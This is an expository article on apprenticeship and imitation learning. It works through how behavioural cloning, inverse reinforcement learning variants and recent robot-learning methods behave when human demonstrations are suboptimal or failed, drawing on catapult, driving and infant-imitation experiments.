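# Apprenticeship learning and the assumption that demonstrations are successful and worth reproducing

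## What does apprenticeship learning assume about the person who demonstrates?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from demonstrations. Researchers also call it imitation learning or learning from demonstration. A person drives a car, flies a model helicopter or moves a robot's arm by hand while a computer records what happens, and an algorithm turns the recording into a controller that works without the person. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the computer records. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), lists ALVINN among the field's earliest successes. In that 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project, a neural network with one hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

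The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function that scores states or actions, and the machine searches by trial and error for the behaviour with the highest expected total score. Writing that function can be hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". The true reward may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but an algorithm cannot use it in that form, so in practice engineers adjust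 the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. It is much easier to show a young adult how to drive than to give them a formula for it.

### One task, two ways of learning it

A much smaller task illustrates the basic concepts. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2012) had a robot use a single joint to launch a ball from a catapult into a basket on the opposite wall. The *state* is the joint's angle, and the *action* is the velocity at which it moves next. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, which here means the probability of each velocity at each angle. For one comparison, Grollman and Billard also wrote a reward function, $e^{-|y|}$, where $y$ is the vertical distance between the ball and the lip of the basket when the ball reaches the wall. A ball level with the lip scores 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the distance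 grows. A demonstration is a list of angles and velocities recorded while a person physically guides the arm through a throw.

Behavioural cloning treats that list as an ordinary prediction problem: given the angle, predict the velocity that the person chose, without using any information about the basket. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would make the recorded throws sensible, and usually a second algorithm then optimises the robot's behaviour for that function. Osa and colleagues advise picking whichever method gives the more compact description of the task. For a four-legged robot choosing footholds, a reward for stable ground carries over to new terrain, unlike a record of where the feet went. For tying a knot, a good reward function is hard to find, and copying the path of the hands is simpler.

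### Three claims in one sentence

Both routes usually rest on the same assumption about the demonstrator. According to *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011), the field assumes that demonstrations "are successful, and are appropriate to reproduce". This assumption combines three claims. The demonstrator pursues the goal that the learner is supposed to pursue, achieves it, and acts in a way that suits the learner, which has its own body and view of the scene.

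A method can drop one of these assumptions and still depend on the others. Abbeel and Ng's method still depends on the second if the robot is to succeed at the task, although they assume only that the expert "is trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise some unknown reward. They prove that the learned policy will perform about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward. If the demonstrator's ball lands short of the basket every time, a robot whose ball also lands short fully satisfies that guarantee. In their own grid-world experiments, the expert followed an optimal policy.

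In their workshop paper *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), Grollman and Billard explicitly dropped the second claim, that the demonstrator succeeds. They listed two assumptions they still needed. One is that the human is attempting the task, which is the first of the three claims, and the other is that the human tries to correct for failures from one attempt to the next.

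### How demonstrations go wrong

Suppose that in the catapult example the ball goes in when the arm releases it at 97 to 103 degrees per second. One demonstrator has an unsteady hand and throws at 92, 95, 105 and 108. All four throws miss, but their average is 100, so a learner that averages them gets the ball in. These errors are random, so more demonstrations improve the average. A second demonstrator makes a systematic error by misjudging the distance, and throws at 86, 89, 91 and 94. The average is 90, so the learner misses too, and a thousand more throws of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong speed.

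The learner cannot tell from the two lists of speeds which demonstrator is which. It would need to know where the balls landed, or what they were for. Grollman and Billard make the general point that following the average only makes sense when the attempts spread evenly around success, which they call "a very strong assumption" for failed demonstrations. Noise can also come from the equipment. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard taught a robot ping-pong from failed demonstrations in a highly noisy and uncertain setting, where a missed ball is weak evidence of a bad stroke.

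A demonstration can contain an error and still achieve the task. A throw that drops in off the rim after a needless wobble is *suboptimal*, meaning it earns less of the true reward than was possible. A *failed* demonstration does not achieve the task at all. *Track-and-Complete* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) uses six videos from a collection called Oops! in which people fail at such things as a box jump, a backflip and a handstand. These are sincere attempts with the right goal and often a usable beginning, but a humanoid robot that copied one to the end would also copy the failure.

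Staged failure breaks the first claim. Grollman and Billard took part of their inspiration from a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, in which 18-month-old children performed acts that they had only seen an adult fail to complete. The adult was pretending to fail, but in a way designed to make the intended act recognisable. An operator who drops an object on request, to fill a quota of failures in a robot's training data, doesn't have to do that, and the misses may cluster wherever it was convenient to miss. A learner has reason to search near failed attempts if the demonstrator was honestly trying and getting close, but that reason disappears when the failures are staged.

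A successful demonstration can also fail when the learner repeats it. In *Robot learning by observing humans activities and modeling failures*, Michieletto, Rizzi and Menegatti recorded 12 actors throwing a ball overhead three times each. The actors did not know they were teaching a robot. The researchers discarded two recordings with too little data. The other 34 throws all succeeded, so they would pass any test of the demonstrator's skill. But when the researchers transferred them to NAO, a small humanoid robot facing a basket 40 cm away, only 11 went in. The robot's forearm was so short that its elbow alone could throw a ball no more than 5 cm, so the researchers had to use the movement of the human elbow to drive the robot's shoulder. Noise from the camera made the robot's movement match the human's even less closely.

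### Why researchers accepted the assumption, and who pays for it

Although the assumption can be wrong in many ways, it is useful because a competent demonstration saves an enormous amount of searching. The throw requires accurate velocity at particular moments, and Grollman and Billard note that random exploration is unlikely to find it. One good example lets the learner start close to a solution. Osa and colleagues report theoretical work from 2017 in which imitation may need exponentially fewer samples than trial and error, along with many experiments that also favour imitation. They also give the example of ski jumpers, who took decades to recognise the merits of holding their skis in a V, a technique that small adjustments to the older style would not have produced. Once a few athletes had won with it in the 1990s, the rest adopted it.

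Learning from successful demonstrations saves the robot effort, but the demonstrator has to master the task first. Papers on robot learning usually report how good the final controller is and how long the robot took to learn, sometimes how long the teaching took, and almost never how long the human needed to master the task. Grollman and Billard (in the 2012 paper) call this a hidden cost. It is negligible for picking up a cup, but for acrobatic helicopter flight or riding a unicycle, experimenters have to pay a trained expert or acquire the skill themselves, and they throw away the recordings of failed attempts. Even in the catapult task, people needed 3.5 attempts on average to get the ball in. In an abstract test with four parameters to set and only one correct combination, they needed more than 50. A method that accepts only successes uses only the last of those attempts.

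The need for a demonstrator who can already do the task also undercuts the original promise that ordinary users could teach a robot without hiring a programmer. Users who want a robot to do something they cannot do themselves must first learn to do it or hire someone who can.

This assumption has persisted despite better hardware and larger networks. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) describe robot policies as trained primarily on successful demonstrations, although failures are unavoidable when people collect the data. Idrees and Choi find the same requirement in methods that teach humanoid robots from video, and add that researchers often have to film new demonstrations to meet it.

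### A different problem: compounding error

The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning arises even when the demonstrator is competent. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recording contains no examples of how to get back from the verge. If a model trained on this recording drifts a little, it enters states its training data never covered, makes worse choices there, and drifts further.

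Suppose the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it stays among states that the demonstrator visited. If errors didn't affect later steps, a task of $T$ steps would produce about $\varepsilon T$ of them. But a single error can take the clone to an unfamiliar state, where it may err at every remaining step. Each of the $T$ steps therefore has a probability $\varepsilon$ of starting a run of up to $T$ errors, so the worst case is on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$ errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is about 10 errors instead of 0.1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic growth. For robots that move through a continuous range of positions, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as $2^T$.

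All of these results measure the learner against the demonstrator. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, with $\pi^*$ for the best possible policy, $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ for the demonstrator's and $\hat\pi$ for the learner's. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{demo}})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Compounding error belongs to the second bracket. The first bracket is the demonstrator's own shortfall, which remains unchanged even if the learner copies perfectly. Textbooks sometimes conflate the two. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) discusses imperfect demonstrations under the heading of covariate shift, the mismatch between the states a learner trained on and those it later meets, and observes that even perfect imitation of a flawed demonstration performs badly. That is true, but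 covariate shift is not the cause, because a perfect imitator starting from the same situations meets the same states as the demonstrator.

Researchers disagree about how much of the second bracket is inevitable. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares its own experiments, where cloning got markedly worse on longer tasks, with earlier ones that found little such effect. The comparison suggests that the deeper cause may be misspecification rather than a shortage of data. Misspecification means that no policy available to the learner can match the demonstrator's.

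The two problems also call for different remedies. The standard remedy for drift is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner performs the task, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged data. Another remedy is to inject noise while an expert demonstrates, so that the recording includes recoveries. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces this method to work from 2017. Both remedies depend more on the demonstrator's competence than plain cloning does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger with a human expert in a kart-racing game and a near-optimal planning program in Super Mario Bros. If they had used the person who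 always throws too softly, they would have collected the same mistake in a wider range of states.

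## What does each method learn when the demonstrator fails?

Suppose a person throws a ball at a basket ten times and hits it three times. The true reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and a robot learning from these throws could hit every time. The best policy scores $J(\pi^*) = 1$ per throw and the demonstrator scores $J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) = 0.3$, a shortfall of 0.7. Depending on the method, a robot trained on these throws will hit 30% of the time, every time, never, or at a rate the method does not determine.

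To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore angles and speeds and treat a hit and a miss as two actions that a thrower can choose between. A policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of a hit. Real throwers can choose a speed but not whether they hit, and maximum-entropy IRL is sensitive to this difference. Most of the methods also need *features*, measurable quantities that the reward might depend on. Here one feature counts hits and another counts misses. A policy's *feature expectations* are the expected totals of each, $(p, 1-p)$, and the demonstrator's are $(0.3, 0.7)$.

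### Behavioural cloning copies the hit rate

Behavioural cloning picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the action that the demonstrator took in state $s_i$. For the ten throws the sum is $3\log p + 7\log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.3$, so the clone hits 30% of the time. A policy that always hits gets the worst score there is, minus infinity, because it could never have produced the seven misses. In the terms of the earlier equation, the learner's own error is zero and the demonstrator's whole shortfall of 0.7 remains.

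Many controllers output one definite action instead of a probability, which can make the result worse. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with a simple clone that always took the expert's most common observed action in each region of the map. Applied to the ten throws, that rule misses every time, though it would hit every time if the thrower hit 6 in 10.

### Ng and Russell's condition fits only an indifferent reward

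*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early formulation of the problem, explicitly assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. It defines inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Later researchers call these the feasible reward set.

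The derivation starts from the ordinary test of whether an action is optimal, as Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. Number the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the states that follow, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The demonstrator's choice is optimal if no other action leads to states of higher value, $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$, and substituting for $V$ turns this into a condition on the reward alone:

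$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell treat this as the central difficulty. They propose choosing the reward under which the observed policy is optimal and beats its alternatives by the widest margin.

The condition is written for a policy with one action per state. The thrower uses two, and both can belong to an optimal policy only if neither is better than the other, so $R(\text{hit}) \ge R(\text{miss})$ and $R(\text{miss}) \ge R(\text{hit})$. The reward must therefore be equal for hitting and missing. Every policy is optimal for that reward, so a robot that optimises it may hit always, never or at any rate in between. Choosing the reward that separates the two actions most sharply doesn't help, because every reward that meets the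 condition gives them the same value.

If the thrower had missed all ten times, the method would give a more definite answer. The feasible rewards would be all those with $R(\text{miss}) \ge R(\text{hit})$, and the sharpest separation would come from a reward that favours missing as strongly as possible. A method that assumes the demonstrator is optimal interprets consistent failure as a desire to fail, and only the three lucky hits prevent that conclusion in the earlier example.

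### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a better policy and then dilutes it

Abbeel and Ng sidestep the problem of identifying the reward. They assume only that it is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$. The expected reward of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ stands for its feature expectations, and two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. Approximate matching is enough too. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then

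$$|w \cdot \mu(\hat\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \ \le\ \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\hat\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \ \le\ \epsilon$$

whenever the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. The learner doesn't need to know what the expert wants, as long as it accumulates about the same amount of everything the expert might want.

The algorithm builds up a list of policies until some mixture of them matches the expert:

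1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin $t$.
3. If $t$ is no larger than $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the run on the ten throws starts with a policy that always hits, whose feature expectations are $(1, 0)$. The demonstrator's differ from these by $(-0.7, +0.7)$, so the weights that most favour the demonstrator are about $(-0.71, +0.71)$, with a margin of 0.99. This reward is negative for hits and positive for misses, so its optimal policy always misses and has feature expectations $(0, 1)$. When the algorithm returns to step 2, the demonstrator hits less often than "always hit" and more often than "always miss". No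 weights give the demonstrator a higher reward than both policies, so the widest margin is 0 and the algorithm stops with those two policies on its list.

For any weights, at least one policy on the list is guaranteed to do as well as the expert to within $\epsilon$. For the true weights, $(1, 0)$, that policy is "always hit". Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. A person can test the policies and pick one, and needs to examine at most one more policy than there are features. Alternatively, a program can compute the mixture that comes closest to the expert's feature expectations, which here is 30% "always hit" and 70% "always miss". The robot then chooses between the two at random before each throw, with those probabilities. It hits only 30% of the time, even though a perfect policy is available, because the mixture is chosen to resemble the expert.

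A person watching both policies would immediately choose "always hit", but only because they know the ball is supposed to go in, which the algorithm never knew. Finding "always hit" also took some luck in the choice of starting policy. If the starting policy hits half the time, the first inferred reward again favours misses, so the algorithm adds "always miss" to its list and stops. The best policy on that list hits 50% of the time. The algorithm adds "always hit" only if the starting policy hits less often than the demonstrator's 30%, and the list otherwise includes it only if the starting policy already hits 100% of the time.

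More demonstrations don't help, because they only make the estimate of the 30% more precise. Abbeel and Ng prove that $m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ recorded runs are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability $1 - \delta$, where $k$ is the number of features. For a single throw with two features, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, this is about 1,750 throws.

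Syed and Schapire object in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that matching guarantees that the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, claims that the framework never outperforms the expert and reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. That is right about the automatic mixture but too strong for the whole method, since a person who picks a policy from the list can get one far better than the expert's.

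The post also explains why the intermediate rewards can be so strange. Step 2 is in effect a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far, and Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, can perform it. The resulting "reward" reflects how the expert differs from the robot, whether or not the difference is good. In the post's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the robot cannot learn to do. The classifier may then use the star to identify the human, and a robot trained to pursue stars could score very few points even if it could have matched the human's score in another way. The guarantee no longer holds in this case because the learner cannot reproduce the expert's feature expectations, even though the demonstrator has done nothing wrong.

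### Maximum-entropy IRL can reward the misses

Matching leaves much undetermined. Many policies can share the same feature expectations, and many rewards can make the same policy optimal. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the matching requirement and add a rule for breaking ties. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories $\xi$ that match the demonstrator's features, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to the least beyond the match. The solution has the form

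$$P(\xi) \ \propto\ e^{\,w \cdot f(\xi)},$$

where $f(\xi)$ is the trajectory's feature totals. (Ziebart and colleagues put a minus sign in the exponent and treat $w$ as costs.) The weights serve as the inferred reward. Someone who behaves this way is *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are likelier but errors happen.

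For the ten throws, write $r_h$ and $r_m$ for the inferred rewards of a hit and a miss. Then

$$\frac{e^{r_h}}{e^{r_h} + e^{r_m}} = 0.3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_h - r_m = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx -0.85.$$

The inferred reward is higher for misses than for hits. The fitting procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight by the demonstrated feature total minus the total the current model predicts. With both weights at zero, the model predicts hits half the time. The demonstrator hits only 30% of the time, so the first step lowers the weight on hits by 0.2 and raises the weight on misses by 0.2. The predicted hit rate falls to 40%, then to 35% after another step, and the adjustments shrink toward zero as it approaches 30%.

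A robot could now use either the fitted distribution or the fitted reward, with very different results. The fitted distribution hits 30% of the time, consistent with Ziebart and colleagues' guarantee that it earns nearly the same reward as the demonstrator. A robot trained to maximise the fitted reward always misses and scores 0, which adds a loss of 0.3 to the demonstrator's shortfall of 0.7. People often use inverse reinforcement learning because they want a reward to optimise in new situations, but here optimising the reward causes the extra loss.

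The method infers a reward with the wrong sign because of how it represents mistakes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the demonstrator in these models as someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. With the true reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the model predicts hits $e/(e+1) = 73\%$ of the time. Because there are only two options, scaling the reward down moves this figure towards 50% but never below it. The model can therefore fit a hit rate of 30% only by assigning a higher reward to a miss than to a hit, as if the thrower preferred to miss.

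The same treatment of error gives the method a great advantage over Ng and Russell's condition. Gleave and Toyer note that the model can accommodate demonstrations that are perfectly optimal only for a trivial reward. If the thrower hits 6 times in 10, the inferred difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx +0.41$. A robot that optimises this reward hits every time, whereas a clone still hits 60% of the time. Optimising the fitted reward exaggerates whatever the demonstrator does more often than the model's baseline.

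That can work well when competent people make occasional errors. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, using features of each road segment such as its type and number of lanes. Its route recommendations used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. With that much data, one driver's wrong turn has little effect on the weights.

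#### The answer depends on how many ways there are to miss

The baseline needs more attention than it usually gets, because it comes from whoever sets up the model. So far there has been one way to hit and one way to miss. Suppose the model lists $n$ equally available ways to miss (short, long, wide to the left and so on), and a single feature still counts them all as misses. Then

$$\frac{e^{r_h}}{e^{r_h} + n\,e^{r_m}} = 0.3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_h - r_m = \ln\frac{0.3\,n}{0.7}.$$

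For the same ten throws, the learned reward for a hit minus that for a miss is −0.85 if there is one way to miss, −0.15 if there are two, and +0.25 if there are three. A robot that optimises the reward therefore always misses in the first two cases and always hits in the third.

Describing the action in finer detail makes the effect larger. In the catapult example from the previous section, a throw succeeded at speeds between 97 and 103 degrees per second. If the arm can move at any speed from 0 to 200, only 3% of speeds hit the basket. A person who hits 30% of the time therefore hits ten times as often as random throwing would, and the inferred difference is +2.6. Someone who describes the task by its speeds can recover the right goal from a thrower who usually misses, if the misses share a feature and the model includes the many bad throws that the person avoided.

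It doesn't help with the demonstrator who misjudged the distance, whose throws at 86 to 94 all fell short. Because the recording contains no hits, the inferred reward for hitting falls without limit, no matter how many ways there are to miss. A later section discusses whether any method can separate a person's errors from their preferences in general.

The original formulation maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes randomness in the environment as well as in the demonstrator's choices. Gleave and Toyer show that this biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The causal version, which they described in 2022 as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, counts only the randomness in the choice of action, given what the agent knows at that moment. Both versions give −0.85 for the ten throws, because each button has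 a definite result.

### Syed and Schapire's method always hits, if someone tells it what counts as good

Syed and Schapire keep Abbeel and Ng's setting and replace the target. Instead of asking the learner to resemble the demonstrator, they ask it to beat the demonstrator by as much as possible under the least favourable reward. They require the designer to specify each feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. The unknown weights are then never negative, and they sum to 1. The objective is

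$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\,\big],$$

where $\psi$ is a policy or a mixture of policies. It describes a game between two players. One player chooses the policy, and the other chooses the weights so as to make that policy look as bad as possible beside the demonstrator. The value $v^*$ is never negative, since for any given weights an optimal policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. When it is positive, the learner beats the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

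In the throwing example, the designer counts hits as $+1$ and misses as $-1$. The demonstrator's feature expectations become $(0.3, -0.7)$, and those of a policy that hits with probability $p$ become $(p, -(1-p))$. The policy leads the demonstrator by $p - 0.3$ on both features, so the opponent can't change the margin by shifting weight between them. The best choice is therefore $p = 1$, which means the robot always hits. Its margin on each feature is 0.7, equal to the demonstrator's miss rate.

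Syed and Schapire use a *multiplicative weights* algorithm to find this policy in larger problems. It starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it computes an optimal policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's, and shrinks the weights most on features where the policy is furthest ahead. This shifts weight toward features where the learner lags, so later policies are optimized more for those features. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows as $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features, compared with $k\ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

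Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features rewarded speed, staying on the road and not touching other cars. One demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road. A final test had no demonstrator, and the algorithm searched for the policy with the best worst-case score.

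| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | The demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deliberately bad | The demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Deliberately bad | Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Deliberately bad | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
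| None | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched the saboteur's results to the last digit. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove safely, but it got the same results with no demonstrator, so its safe driving came from the designer's labelling of speed as good and collisions as bad. The bad demonstrations only set a minimum level of performance that was easy to exceed.

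With the fast demonstrator, the car kept to top speed and had about half as many collisions as the demonstrator, whereas without a demonstrator the algorithm had chosen medium speed and no collisions. Slowing down would have put the learner behind the demonstrator on speed, and the opponent in the game would then have put all its weight on speed. The true weights are unspecified, so we can't tell whether half a collision per second at top speed is better than none at medium speed. A demonstrator who is good at one thing and reckless about another can make a learner using this method more reckless.

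The throwing example also makes the method look better than it should. The only outcomes are a hit and a miss, so saying which is good specifies the whole reward and makes the ten throws unnecessary. In driving, it is easy to say whether each feature is good or bad but hard to weigh the features against each other, so demonstrations are still useful. If the designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing that for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, because exceeding the demonstrator on a feature means falling short on its negative. The algorithm then goes back to mimicking the demonstrator, which in the throwing example means hitting 30% of the time.

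### What happened when researchers trained on worse demonstrations

The arithmetic assumes that each method has an exact model of the task and optimises perfectly. Experiments with robot arms have limited data and imperfect training, and they often use demonstrations with milder flaws than outright failure.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a collection of manipulation tasks and recordings that provides the best-known comparison of human operators. For several simulated tasks, one proficient operator supplied 200 demonstrations. A mixed group of six operators, whom the researchers classed as two worse, two adequate and two better, supplied 50 each. On the harder tasks, policies trained on the mixed group's 300 demonstrations tended to succeed less often than policies trained on the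 proficient operator's 200.

The six people also have different styles, so that gap reflects both lack of skill and lack of consistency. Training on each skill group separately is a cleaner test because it holds the number of people and recordings fixed. There too, the better operators' demonstrations generally produced better policies. But robomimic groups demonstrations by the operator's skill rather than by whether the attempt succeeded, so its results are more about suboptimal demonstrations, such as a slow or roundabout way of picking something up, than about failed ones.

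Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, tested failures directly. Their method, Cago, uses demonstrations mainly as a series of waypoints. It counts how often the robot has reached each recorded state, finds the furthest one that the robot reaches reliably, and sets the next goal near that point, usually within 10% of the demonstration's length. The robot tries to reach that goal and then explores from there. It also practises in a learned simulation of the environment, where it earns more reward the fewer steps it has left to its goal. As the robot improves, the goals move towards the end of the task.

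They first degraded the demonstrations without trying to make them fail. In one version they deleted 20% of the recorded observations, in another they added a little random noise to the expert program's actions, and in a third they replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The tasks were pushing a bottle with a stick, taking a nut off a peg, and turning a pen with a simulated hand. The table gives the success rates after a million training steps, averaged over five runs. It has gaps for the pen task because the researchers had no expert program for that task whose actions they could corrupt.

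| Demonstrations | Bottle and stick | Nut and peg | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Observations deleted | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Noise added to actions | 0.97 | 0.88 | – |
| Some actions random | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |

Cago's performance barely dropped, and on the nut-and-peg task it did considerably better with random actions mixed into the demonstrations. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the pauses and detours in those demonstrations, which cover more of the states the robot may later encounter. Injecting noise while an expert demonstrates is meant to reduce compounding error in a similar way.

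The harder test used sets in which 30% or 50% of the demonstrations failed, and compared Cago with four other methods. GAIL and PWIL try to match the states and actions in the demonstrations. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the robot when the classifier mistakes one for the other. In the throwing example, a robot that hit more often than 30% would be easier to tell apart from the demonstrator, so it would lose reward for improving. In the tested version of JSRL, the robot first replays part of a demonstration and then takes over, so a failed demonstration can leave it in a bad position. MoDem starts from a behavioural clone and keeps training heavily on the demonstrations.

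Duan and colleagues plot the success rates instead of tabulating them, and report that Cago still performed well at both levels of failure while the other four methods degraded significantly. They attribute this to Cago neither imitating demonstrations nor inferring a reward from them. A failed attempt can still pass through useful intermediate states, and the robot can practise reaching those without copying how the attempt ended.

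That explanation leaves out two things. Cago's exploration phase runs a behavioural clone of the demonstrations, and the researchers found that removing it hurt performance badly, so the method does imitate to some extent. Cago also uses information about which demonstrations succeeded. It has to predict what the finished task looks like, and the researchers trained that predictor only on successful demonstrations, using a success signal from the environment. Anyone with such a signal could delete the failures before training GAIL or PWIL, but the comparison doesn't include that option.

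It is also unclear how much the failures contributed. Cago normally trains on ten demonstrations of each of these tasks, and in a separate test it remained strong on all three with as few as five. If the mixed sets also contained ten, then even at 50% failure they included five successes, which were enough to train on alone. The experiment supports the claim that failed demonstrations did Cago little harm, but not the stronger claim that they helped. Some other methods are claimed to benefit from failures by learning from the failure labels themselves, and others try to improve on poor demonstrations by ranking them. Later sections examine both.

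The researchers made the failures in the stick and peg tasks by adding larger random noise to the actions of a competent expert program, so these weren't human mistakes either. (They don't say where the failed pen demonstrations came from.) Failures caused by random noise resemble those of the thrower with the unsteady hand. A person who has misunderstood how the nut comes off the peg is more like the thrower who misjudged the distance, and the waypoints in that person's recordings would consistently lead to the wrong place.

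## Can a machine learn a task if every demonstration failed?

Cago still needed some successful demonstrations to predict what a finished task looks like. Young children can sometimes do without them. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, gave forty 18-month-olds five objects made in his laboratory, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard on its ends. The others were a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it, a loop that hung on a prong, a string of beads that went into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a post.

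Meltzoff divided the children into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult perform each act three times. Another watched the adult try and fail three times. For example, the adult's hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then too high. The adult showed no disappointment and never mentioned the task. A third group watched the adult handle the objects for just as long without attempting the acts, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object, so each group had 50 chances to complete an act.

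| What the children saw | Acts completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The completed act | 38 |
| Failed attempts only | 40 |
| Objects handled, no attempt | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

The children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the act completed. They took about a second longer on average (5.1 seconds against 4.0), but the difference was not statistically significant, and Meltzoff looked for trial and error in the recordings and found none. They were also capable of copying the failed movements, since nine of the ten children who had watched the adult merely handle the objects reproduced some of those arbitrary movements.

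In a second experiment, 30 children watched a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and another 30 watched mechanical pincers slip off it along the same path. Eighteen children in the first group then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with three in the second. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age interpret people's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals.

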